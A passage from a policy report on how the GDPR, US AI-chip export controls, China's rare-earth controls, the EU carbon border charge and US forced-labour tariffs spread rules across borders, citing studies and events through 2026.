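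Facebook and LinkedIn could extend a settings page to another billion users at little cost, but giving those users enforceable rights would have exposed the companies to more complaints and fines. They avoided this at almost no cost by editing their terms of service. Some smaller companies stopped serving Europe. Two months after the GDPR took effect, more than 1,000 American news sites were still blocking European visitors, according to a count reported by Nieman Lab, a journalism publication. Complying would probably have cost these sites more than they earned from European advertising.

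Several researchers have measured how websites changed after the GDPR, which company announcements don't reliably show. The best evidence for spillover is *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), by Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. For each site, they recorded the requests its pages sent to outside companies, such as advertising networks and analytics services, which often use these requests to track visitors. Websites substantially reduced these requests, including those that the GDPR did not legally bind.

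The study has two weaknesses as evidence for a lasting Brussels Effect. First, public attitudes to tracking changed after the news in March 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, and some sites outside the EU may have reacted to that. Second, the study covered only a short period. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied over 27,000 websites as European visitors saw them, and found that the number of outside technology companies per site fell by 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect but returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. If the reduction did not last for visitors inside the EU, it is unlikely to have lasted elsewhere.

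*The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (2019), by Rob van Eijk, Hadi Asghari and colleagues, tested non-divisibility more directly. They visited 1,500 European, American and Canadian websites from each of 18 countries and checked for cookie notices, the banners that tell visitors about tracking or ask them to accept it. They found notices on 40% of the sites. Whether a site had one depended largely on its domain, such as .fr or .ca, and not on the visitor's location, so most sites had one version for everyone. That version usually suited the site's home market. A French site showed its banner to Canadians, but a Canadian site did not adopt French practice. The exception was sites ending in .com, which treated visitors from inside and outside the EU differently. Many international companies use .com addresses, and the Brussels Effect depends on influencing those companies.

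Thomas Linden and colleagues found more change in companies' privacy policies. In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2020), they compared versions of 6,278 English-language policies from before and after the law. Companies inside and outside the EU had rewritten their policies extensively, with the largest changes in the EU. But companies can easily reuse a privacy policy worldwide, and a longer policy does not show that a company collects less data.

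### Three agreements with the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and its intelligence agencies have wide powers over foreigners' data. The European Commission has never found that the country as a whole protects personal data adequately. It has accepted three successive schemes in which individual American companies promise to follow European-style principles and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, can punish companies that break that promise.

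| Agreement | Adopted | Protection against American surveillance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000 | None of substance | The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | 2016 | An ombudsperson in the State Department | The court struck it down in July 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | 2023 | A presidential order limiting surveillance, and a Data Protection Review Court | In force, with an appeal pending |

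Both rulings came from complaints by Schrems about Facebook. He brought the case against Safe Harbour after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. The court objected that American authorities had general access to people's communications and that Europeans had no legal remedy. In 2020 it found the same basic faults in Privacy Shield. American law still did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and the ombudsperson could not give orders to the intelligence agencies.

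The United States did make concessions. In 2016 Congress let citizens of allied countries sue over some misuse of their records, and the review court created in 2022 can issue binding decisions, which the ombudsperson could not. But noyb objects that this "court" is part of the Justice Department and rests on an order that the president can change at any time, and both points are factually right. Japan also settled its differences with the EU outside its main privacy act, but only after passing a general privacy law and creating an independent regulator.

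The EU came closest to cutting off a large American company's data transfers in 2023. After the court struck down Privacy Shield, companies had fallen back on approved contracts, although the court had told them to check whether American law made the contracts ineffective. Meta, Facebook's parent company, warned investors that without a new agreement it would probably have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring data to the United States and ordered it to suspend the transfers within about five months. Seven weeks later the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework, so Meta never had to suspend them.

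In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the framework against a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament (Wery, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, 2025). Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, which has allowed Microsoft to join the case on the Commission's side (ServerNews, *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США*, 2026).

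A more serious threat came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the FTC without cause. EU treaty law requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision on the framework. The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the decision. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials from both sides said in November that the ruling had no practical effect. The Commission's representative added that it mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Schrems announced a new challenge over the summer but had not filed it by November.

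noyb's statement that the framework has "just collapsed" is wrong as a description of the law, because the decision stands until the Commission withdraws it or the court annuls it. But noyb has the better of the argument about independence. The Commission's answer that FTC members can still enforce companies' promises does not address whether a president could tell them not to. Latombe's appeal may not settle the point, since EU courts normally judge a decision by the facts when the Commission adopted it, and *Slaughter* came three years later.

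The Commission has thus accepted a workaround each time and left most of the enforcement to the court, probably because a real ban would hurt Europe as well. Many European companies process their data with American cloud providers, so withholding the data would cut them off from services they use every day. More than 3,700 organisations now take part in the framework. The EU could ask Japan for new rules because it could credibly leave Japan without a decision, but it has never been willing to leave the United States without one for long.

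### Proposals to loosen the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The Commission said it would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Its most far-reaching change to the GDPR would have narrowed the definition of personal data, and so the information the law covers. The position that member states agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in completely the wrong direction.

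The member states were more generous to AI developers, some of whom had blamed the GDPR for late European releases of their models. Their text would make it easier to train AI on personal data, including some sensitive data, with safeguards. The critique *AI*, by the campaigners at noyb, argues that the text would in effect presume, without asking for people's consent, that a company's interest in AI outweighs their privacy. The EDPB accepted in December 2024 that developers can sometimes rely on such an interest, but they have to justify it case by case. If noyb is right about the text, a general permission would largely replace that assessment. Parliament had not settled its position by late October, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, according to noyb's *Ranking*.

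A smaller change, to the GDPR's record-keeping rules, has gone further. The GDPR exempts most organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping full records of how they use personal data. In late November 2026 Parliament voted to raise the limit to 1,000, except for high-risk uses, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises de moins de 1 000 salariés* (2026). The Commission had proposed 750, as První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) notes. The member states still have to adopt the change formally. It will make little difference to the GDPR's influence abroad, because the companies that could spread European practice are much larger.

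The AI provision could matter more. The Commission justified the package as a way to make European business more competitive, although Washington was also threatening tariffs over EU digital law. The relief would go largely to American companies that hold large amounts of personal data. Brazil and Kenya would keep their laws unless they chose to amend them, so laws copied from the GDPR can outlast the original rule. Spillover through companies is less durable, because a developer that had restricted its training data worldwide only because of the GDPR could drop the restriction everywhere except where another country's law still required it.

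## American export controls on AI chips

The United States has stronger supply leverage over AI developers than the EU gets from withholding personal data. Most developers train their models on chips that American companies design. Companies in a country from which the EU withholds data can usually still get it under an approved contract, but a contract cannot substitute for chips. Since October 2022, the United States has used this leverage mainly to slow China's progress in AI. In January 2025, it also issued a rule that offered chips to most of the world in return for specified conduct, which is the nearest precedent for tying chips to AI safety.

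### The supply chain and the foreign direct product rule

Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market for AI chips, designs its chips with software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, printing the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only commercial supplier. TSMC also depends on American machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material, and ASML's machines contain American parts.

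The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, such as a Taiwanese chip shipped to China, which ordinary export law would not cover. A foreign chip must meet two tests to fall under the rule. It must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also be going to a destination, buyer or use named in the rule. The seller then needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, even if no American company is involved in the sale.

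In 2020 BIS extended the rule to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Foreign chipmakers obey because Washington could otherwise cut off their supply of American tools, spare parts and software. The rule would lose its force if chipmakers could equip a factory without these American products.

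### The controls of October 2022

In October 2022 BIS extended its controls from individual Chinese companies to the whole country, restricting access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial (K&L Gates, *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls*, 2022). ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* counts "2.5" new foreign direct product rules, treating the extension of the rule for blacklisted companies as the half. BIS also barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, so an American engineer at a foreign toolmaker now needed one to service a machine there.

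The original limit on chips combined computing speed with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A year later BIS closed this route by basing the limit on total processing performance (TPP) and on how densely a chip packs that performance. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia responded with the H20, which computes more slowly but has fast memory. In 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 too.

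Nvidia could cheaply make a separate version for China each time, so the controls changed the chips it sold there but not the ones it sold elsewhere. This suited the US government, which was not trying to change chips worldwide.

### How the Netherlands and Japan adopted similar controls

American toolmakers could no longer equip advanced Chinese chip factories after October 2022, but the Dutch company ASML and its Japanese competitors still could, because BIS had not applied the foreign direct product rule to their machines. The United States reached an agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments in January 2023, but none of the three published the terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so in September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV). The Dutch had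 kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure.

Later American rules show more clearly what Washington could offer and threaten. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over some older ASML machines that the Dutch controls did not cover, if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. It exempted countries with an equivalent control. The Netherlands introduced one in September 2024, which let ASML apply for export licences for those machines in The Hague instead of Washington.

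The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this method on a larger scale in December 2024, when it created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists exemptions and incentives for other countries among the main changes. The rules exempted the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. The package also covered 24 more types of equipment and blacklisted 140 more Chinese companies, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). In July, Bloomberg had reported that American officials were warning allies they might use the foreign direct product rule against companies that kept supplying China. Governments could therefore write their own controls or let Washington license their companies' sales.

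This was legal copying through supply leverage, and it happened faster than most copying of REACH or the GDPR. But the Netherlands and Japan are military allies of the United States and share some of its worries about China, so the threat alone probably doesn't explain their decisions. The same threat might not work on a government that disagreed with a rule's purpose.

The controls also never matched completely. The Dutch and Japanese mostly listed types of machine, while the American rules also covered particular factories, uses and people. The countries' rules also differed on maintaining machines already in China. Chinese factories bought what they still could, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Differences remained in April 2026, when members of Congress introduced a bill to tighten equipment controls and bring the Netherlands and Japan into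 line, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) reported that the chairmen of two House committees also warned about gaps in the controls.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up licensing for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips without a licence. China, Russia, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country had a basic quota equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year fell outside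 the quota.

Countries and companies in the middle tier could get more chips by accepting conditions. A government could double its quota by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. A data-centre operator that met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff screening could become a "validated end user" and receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Large cloud companies from the top tier could get approval to build in many countries at once, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

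The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also required a licence for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. BIS added another foreign direct product rule to claim authority over closed models above that threshold that were trained abroad on controlled chips. Customers in other countries could still use a closed model over the internet, because the control applied to copies of the weights.

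The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described the aim as "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". In practice, "responsible" meant keeping chips and weights from China and thieves. The government worried that stolen models could help someone build weapons or attack computer networks, but it addressed this by restricting who could hold the weights. It did not require developers to test their models for dangerous behaviour or show that they had safeguards, and a data centre could qualify for chips whatever models it trained on them.

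### The rule's abandonment and the gap for foreign subsidiaries

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) expected the motives behind the AI diffusion rule to carry over to the next administration. The Trump administration instead announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that BIS also promised a replacement. Chip companies and partner governments had objected to the rule. It placed 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle tier, although all 27 share a single market.

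The rule ended before most of its requirements applied, so it provides almost no evidence on whether governments and data centres would have kept their side of the bargain. It does show how hard such a bargain is to sustain at home, because the companies that supplied the scarce chips wanted to sell more of them and the next president agreed. In July 2025 his administration published an AI Action Plan that promoted exports of American chips, models and software to countries joining "America's AI alliance".

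Deals with individual buyers continued after this change of policy. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42 is good evidence that a buyer will change its conduct to get American chips, though the change was in its choice of supplier.

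The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also created confusion about older controls. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. After May 2025 it was unclear whether the requirement still applied to their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS said in guidance issued in May 2026 that it did (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). By then, hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone through the gap, but this figure is uncertain because it comes from one unnamed source in the chip supply chain who spoke to Reuters. Nvidia said the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter.

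The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that it also left a gap in the rules for chip factories such as TSMC, which no longer had to make extra checks that an order did not come from a Chinese shell company.

### H200 chips for China

The Trump administration was also willing to let companies sell better chips directly to China. In August 2025 it licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 and a similar chip from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, and the companies agreed to give the government 15% of the proceeds. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, again in exchange for a payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

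The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers for use in the United States. If it has sold a million at home, it can send at most 500,000 to China.
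- The exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from each shipment there.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

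The laboratory tests only confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter said, so they are not a safety condition. The customer checks are meant to keep out forbidden users, such as military ones. An approved buyer can train any model as long as the use is not military or otherwise prohibited.

The tests also require the chips to enter the United States, where the government can tax them as imports. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a statute forbids BIS to charge for licences, so the Congressional Research Service had questioned the legality of the 15% arrangement. The day before the H200 rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for chips intended for use in the United States. An H200 made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer therefore incurs the tariff when it enters the United States for testing. The new review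 policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia can't avoid the tariff by shipping straight from Taiwan.

### The rules in late 2026

The most important recent change restricts the renting of computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in a data centre in a third country. BIS restricted this in November 2026 by regulating the chips that go into such data centres.

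The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together towards this threshold. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what developers use to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

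BIS also extended chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared buyers there would pass chips on to China. American companies' own operations in those countries are exempt. Chip factories now have fewer ways to show that an order from an unapproved designer is harmless, which partly addresses McGuire's criticism. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

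| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What officials check |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | In force, with many changes since 2022 | Destination, buyer, use and technical performance |
| H200 rule | In force since January 2026 | American supply, export volume, chip performance and the buyer's customers |
| Remote-access rule | In force since November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027 | Who uses a data centre's chips, and how much computing power they get |
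| AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly repealed in November 2026 | Quotas, data-centre security and the export of model weights |
| Bill on standards for security mechanisms in chips | Introduced in 2025 | Security features of the chip itself |
| Bill on chipmaking equipment | Introduced in April 2026 | Whether allied controls match American ones |

All these measures deal with national security, diversion to forbidden users or the supply of chips to American customers. None requires safety tests of AI models, limits what a model may do or obliges developers to report accidents. Although its title mentions superintelligence, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose of the November rule as preventing circumvention. Washington has also acted on models directly, through a June 2026 export order on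 two of Anthropic's Claude models. Some proposals would make chip sales depend on safety standards, but the chip rules contain no such condition.

### China's rare-earth controls

China also has supply leverage. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025, during the tariff conflict with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. The next month BIS restricted sales of chip-design software to China. BIS lifted that restriction in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies.

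In October 2025 China added five more metals to its export controls and extended the controls to goods made in other countries. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this to the method the United States has long used on semiconductors. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. The technology test closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule. The 0.1% threshold is stricter than the usual American rule on foreign goods with American components, which generally applies above 25% of value. China also planned to review exports for advanced chip production case by case, so a Dutch or Taiwanese company might have needed permission from both China and the United States for the same sale.

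Most of the rules on foreign-made goods had not taken effect when Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in South Korea that autumn. China then suspended the October controls for a year, and for the same period the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The threat of a cut in supply was enough to make Washington postpone an export control. No foreign government had got a comparable concession from the EU over REACH.

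The truce is fragile. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the extension as part of a wider trade truce with Washington. China also extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but kept the ban on sales to military buyers, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The licence requirement from April 2025 also remains in force.

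### Chinese substitutes for American chips

China's other response has been to make its own AI chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series. Estimates of output vary. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Kessler was defending American policy, and Huawei's figure was a plan, so neither figure is a reliable count of working chips. For comparison, analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China in 2024.

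Some of Huawei's chips also contained foreign-made parts. Huawei had used other design companies as fronts to order these from TSMC, in breach of the controls. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that it had obtained more than two million of the main processor dies this way. Each 910C contains two, so the stock was enough for about a million chips. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, was another constraint, because most of it came from South Korea and the December 2024 controls covered it.

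Nvidia lost much of the Chinese market because of the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share there had fallen by nearly half. Easing the controls did not automatically bring those customers back. After Washington approved H20 sales to China that summer, the Chinese government raised security concerns about the chip and urged companies to avoid it.

### Whether each use weakens the leverage

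Critics of the controls argue that every use of supply leverage weakens it, because buyers respond by looking for other suppliers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance while making limited progress towards their goals. But in 2014, long before the controls, China set a goal of building a complete, world-leading chip industry by 2030, so it would have tried to replace American chips anyway. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers captive customers, because Chinese AI companies that preferred Nvidia had to buy from Huawei or look for chips abroad.

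Trade in chipmaking equipment fits this account. American exports of this equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. These figures overstate the decline because they leave out American companies' sales through other countries, but Washington now has fewer direct sales that it can threaten to cut off.

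China was still asking the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory in August 2025, according to the Financial Times, so it probably had not found a good substitute. After nearly three years of controls, the United States therefore still had leverage where the technology was hardest to copy. That leverage may weaken. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, although it had not yet produced working chips.

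The critics are right about a long embargo against a country with the money and engineers to build its own industry. Their argument is weaker for conditions that a buyer can meet. G42 could obtain American chips by giving up Huawei equipment, which was much cheaper than financing a chip industry in Abu Dhabi. Most countries have even less prospect of building one. It would be harder to hold such buyers to a condition if Huawei had enough good chips to export.

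Washington has also weakened its position by relaxing controls in exchange for other benefits. It lifted the software restrictions in return for magnets and licensed the H20 in return for revenue. A government that dislikes an American condition now has reason to think it can bargain for an exemption, especially if it controls something the United States needs.

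## The EU carbon border charge and US tariffs over forced labour

Two measures that took effect in 2026 test whether governments can still use access to their markets as leverage during tariff conflicts. Since 1 January, importers have owed the EU a charge for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories emit in making steel, cement and a few other goods. Since 24 July, the United States has imposed tariffs on 60 trading partners that, in its view, fail to keep out imports made with forced labour. Both measures make importers pay instead of banning the goods, and importers pay less if the exporting country adopts a similar rule.

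### How the EU calculates the carbon charge

European makers of steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser need a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) so that foreign competitors would face a similar cost on what they sell in Europe. Importers only had to report emissions during a transitional period from October 2023 to the end of 2025, according to the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025). For goods imported since then, they must buy one certificate for each tonne of emissions the charge covers.

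The EU still gives its own producers many permits free, so it makes a matching subtraction for imports. EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, from the association of European steel distributors, gives a formula that works out as follows:

Charge = (emissions − benchmark × CBAM factor) × certificate price − carbon price already paid

The benchmark is the emissions of an efficient producer. The CBAM factor is 97.5% in 2026 and falls to zero by 2034, as the EU withdraws the free permits. In 2026 the Commission sets the certificate price each quarter from the average auction price of EU permits, according to the European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026). The certificate price was €75.36 in the first quarter.

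Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and that the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes (both figures are invented). The charge covers 2 − (1.4 × 0.975) = 0.635 tonnes, which costs €47.85. Now suppose that the steelmaker's own country also requires permits, and that it gives the steelmaker permits for 1.4 tonnes free and sells it the other 0.6 at €20 a tonne. The steelmaker has paid €12 at home, so the importer owes the EU €35.85. In 2034, when no free permits are left, the charge on the same steel would be €150.72 before any deduction, if the certificate price had not changed.

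The carbon cost of the exported steel is €47.85 with or without the foreign permits, but with them €12 of it stays in the exporting country. That revenue gives a finance ministry a reason to introduce carbon pricing. The steelmaker has little reason to lobby for carbon pricing, because it saves nothing on its European sales and has to pay for permits on its other sales too. The pressure for legal copying therefore comes mainly from the government's interest in revenue, rather than from the lobbying by exporters that Bradford described.

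The EU carbon border charge is likely to have weak company spillover, because a steel company with both old and new plants can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. It then pays a lower charge without reducing its total emissions.

### Carbon pricing in exporting countries

In November 2026 the Commission settled which foreign carbon prices importers may deduct from the border charge. Haas (2026) reports in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that a foreign scheme must be compulsory and must apply to goods sold at home as well as exports. A tax that India levied only on exports to Europe would therefore not qualify. Importers can deduct only what the producer paid after free permits and refunds, and an independent certifier must check claims based on actual payments.

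The rules recognise carbon pricing schemes in Turkey, China, India, South Korea, Britain and several other places, but importers get a deduction only if a carbon price was paid. A plant that receives all its permits free has paid none, and Global ELR's *European Commission publishes draft implementing rules on CBAM carbon price deductions* (2026) notes that a low price earns only a small deduction.

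Officials in Turkey, India, Brazil and China have all cited the EU charge when discussing carbon pricing, but it explains some of their plans better than others:

- **Turkey** is the strongest case. It sells about 40% of its exports to the EU, and its parliament passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for emissions trading. The government planned to start with a pilot phase and free permits, which would earn little or no deduction.
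- **Brazil** passed an emissions trading law in December 2024 but is phasing it in over several years, so its companies do not yet have to buy permits.
- **India** adopted its carbon trading scheme in 2023. It sets targets for emissions per unit of output, and plants that miss them must buy credits. The scheme grew out of an older one for energy efficiency.
- **China** extended its carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. It had planned to include these industries before the EU proposed its charge in 2021, so the EU may have affected the timing more than the decision.

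Worldwide totals for carbon pricing are even weaker evidence of EU influence. The European Commission counts about 80 schemes, covering about 28% of global emissions in 2025, but many of them are older than the border charge.

Britain will introduce its own version of the border charge in 2027. According to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026), the government's indicative rates imply a much lower cost than the EU's. Britain and the EU may link their carbon markets, but an adviser at the accountancy firm EY warned that differences between the two systems could still delay mutual exemptions (Silva, 2026, *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*). Until those exemptions take effect, exporters on both sides face the sort of duplicate paperwork that local versions of REACH created.

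### What the EU conceded

The EU softened the charge before anyone had to pay it. In October 2025 it exempted importers of less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year. The exemption removed about 90% of importers but kept about 99% of the emissions covered. The Council of the EU expected small businesses and individuals to benefit most. The same reform delayed certificate sales until 2027. These changes were part of the EU's own campaign to simplify its laws, so they are weak evidence that foreign pressure softened the charge.

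American pressure is easier to see in the August 2025 joint statement on trade, in which the Commission promised to work on "additional flexibilities" after the United States raised concerns about small American companies, but did not grant the country an exemption. In their January 2026 trade deal, the EU assured India that it would receive any flexibility given to another country. This makes a special exemption for the United States harder to grant, since the EU would have to offer the same terms to India, a large steel exporter.

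Politics inside Europe also affected the charge. Farmers complained about the cost of imported fertiliser, and in January 2026 the Commission said it might suspend the charge on fertiliser. EU permit prices peaked above €92 that month, then fell after the Commission signalled that it would revise the permit system. In the invented example, this fall lowers the charge on a tonne of steel from about €58 to €48. A foreign government can therefore benefit from European industry's lobbying without winning any concession.

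The Commission has otherwise pressed ahead with the charge and proposed extending it to more goods made from steel and aluminium. Importers without verified emissions figures must use default values, which include a mark-up, though the Commission is phasing it in, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues CBAM Operational Rules and Proposes Downstream Extension*.

No importer has yet paid for a certificate. Sales begin on 1 February 2027, according to Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. Importers must hand over their first certificates by 30 September 2027 or pay a penalty of €100 per tonne, according to Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) First Release of CBAM Certificate Price*. But the charges importers owe are already affecting small Indian steel exporters, who face extra costs and weaker European demand,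 according to Das (2026), in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*.

### The American investigations and tariffs

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs or other penalties against foreign practices judged unfair. On 12 March 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) used it to open investigations into whether the EU and 59 countries each banned imports made with forced labour and enforced the ban. The investigations did not cover forced labour in a country's own factories, as the Indian trade analyst Ajay Srivastava pointed out in The Tribune's *US tariff over forced labour*. The US was asking other governments to copy its own import ban, Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930.

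There is a good argument for wanting other countries to copy the American ban. A 2021 American law presumes that goods from Xinjiang, in western China, involve forced labour. Some solar manufacturers responded by setting up separate supply chains for the United States while still selling panels with Xinjiang material elsewhere. This worked because other markets allowed those panels. If those markets enforced bans of their own, keeping separate supply chains would no longer be profitable.

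USTR announced in June that all 60 economies had failed. It found that 54 had no effective ban and that Canada, Ecuador, the EU, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan had a ban but did not enforce it properly (ST&R, *Section 301 Investigations Forced Labor*, 2026). It proposed a tariff of 10% for 14 economies and 12.5% for the other 46. The final decision of 23 July gave the lower rate to governments that had a ban, had promised one in a trade agreement or had a partial system that kept out some goods (USTR, 2026). Nineteen economies now face the 10% rate and 41 face 12.5%. The rate includes the ordinary customs duty for the EU, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, and is added to that duty for the rest.

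### Bans promised, adopted and enforced

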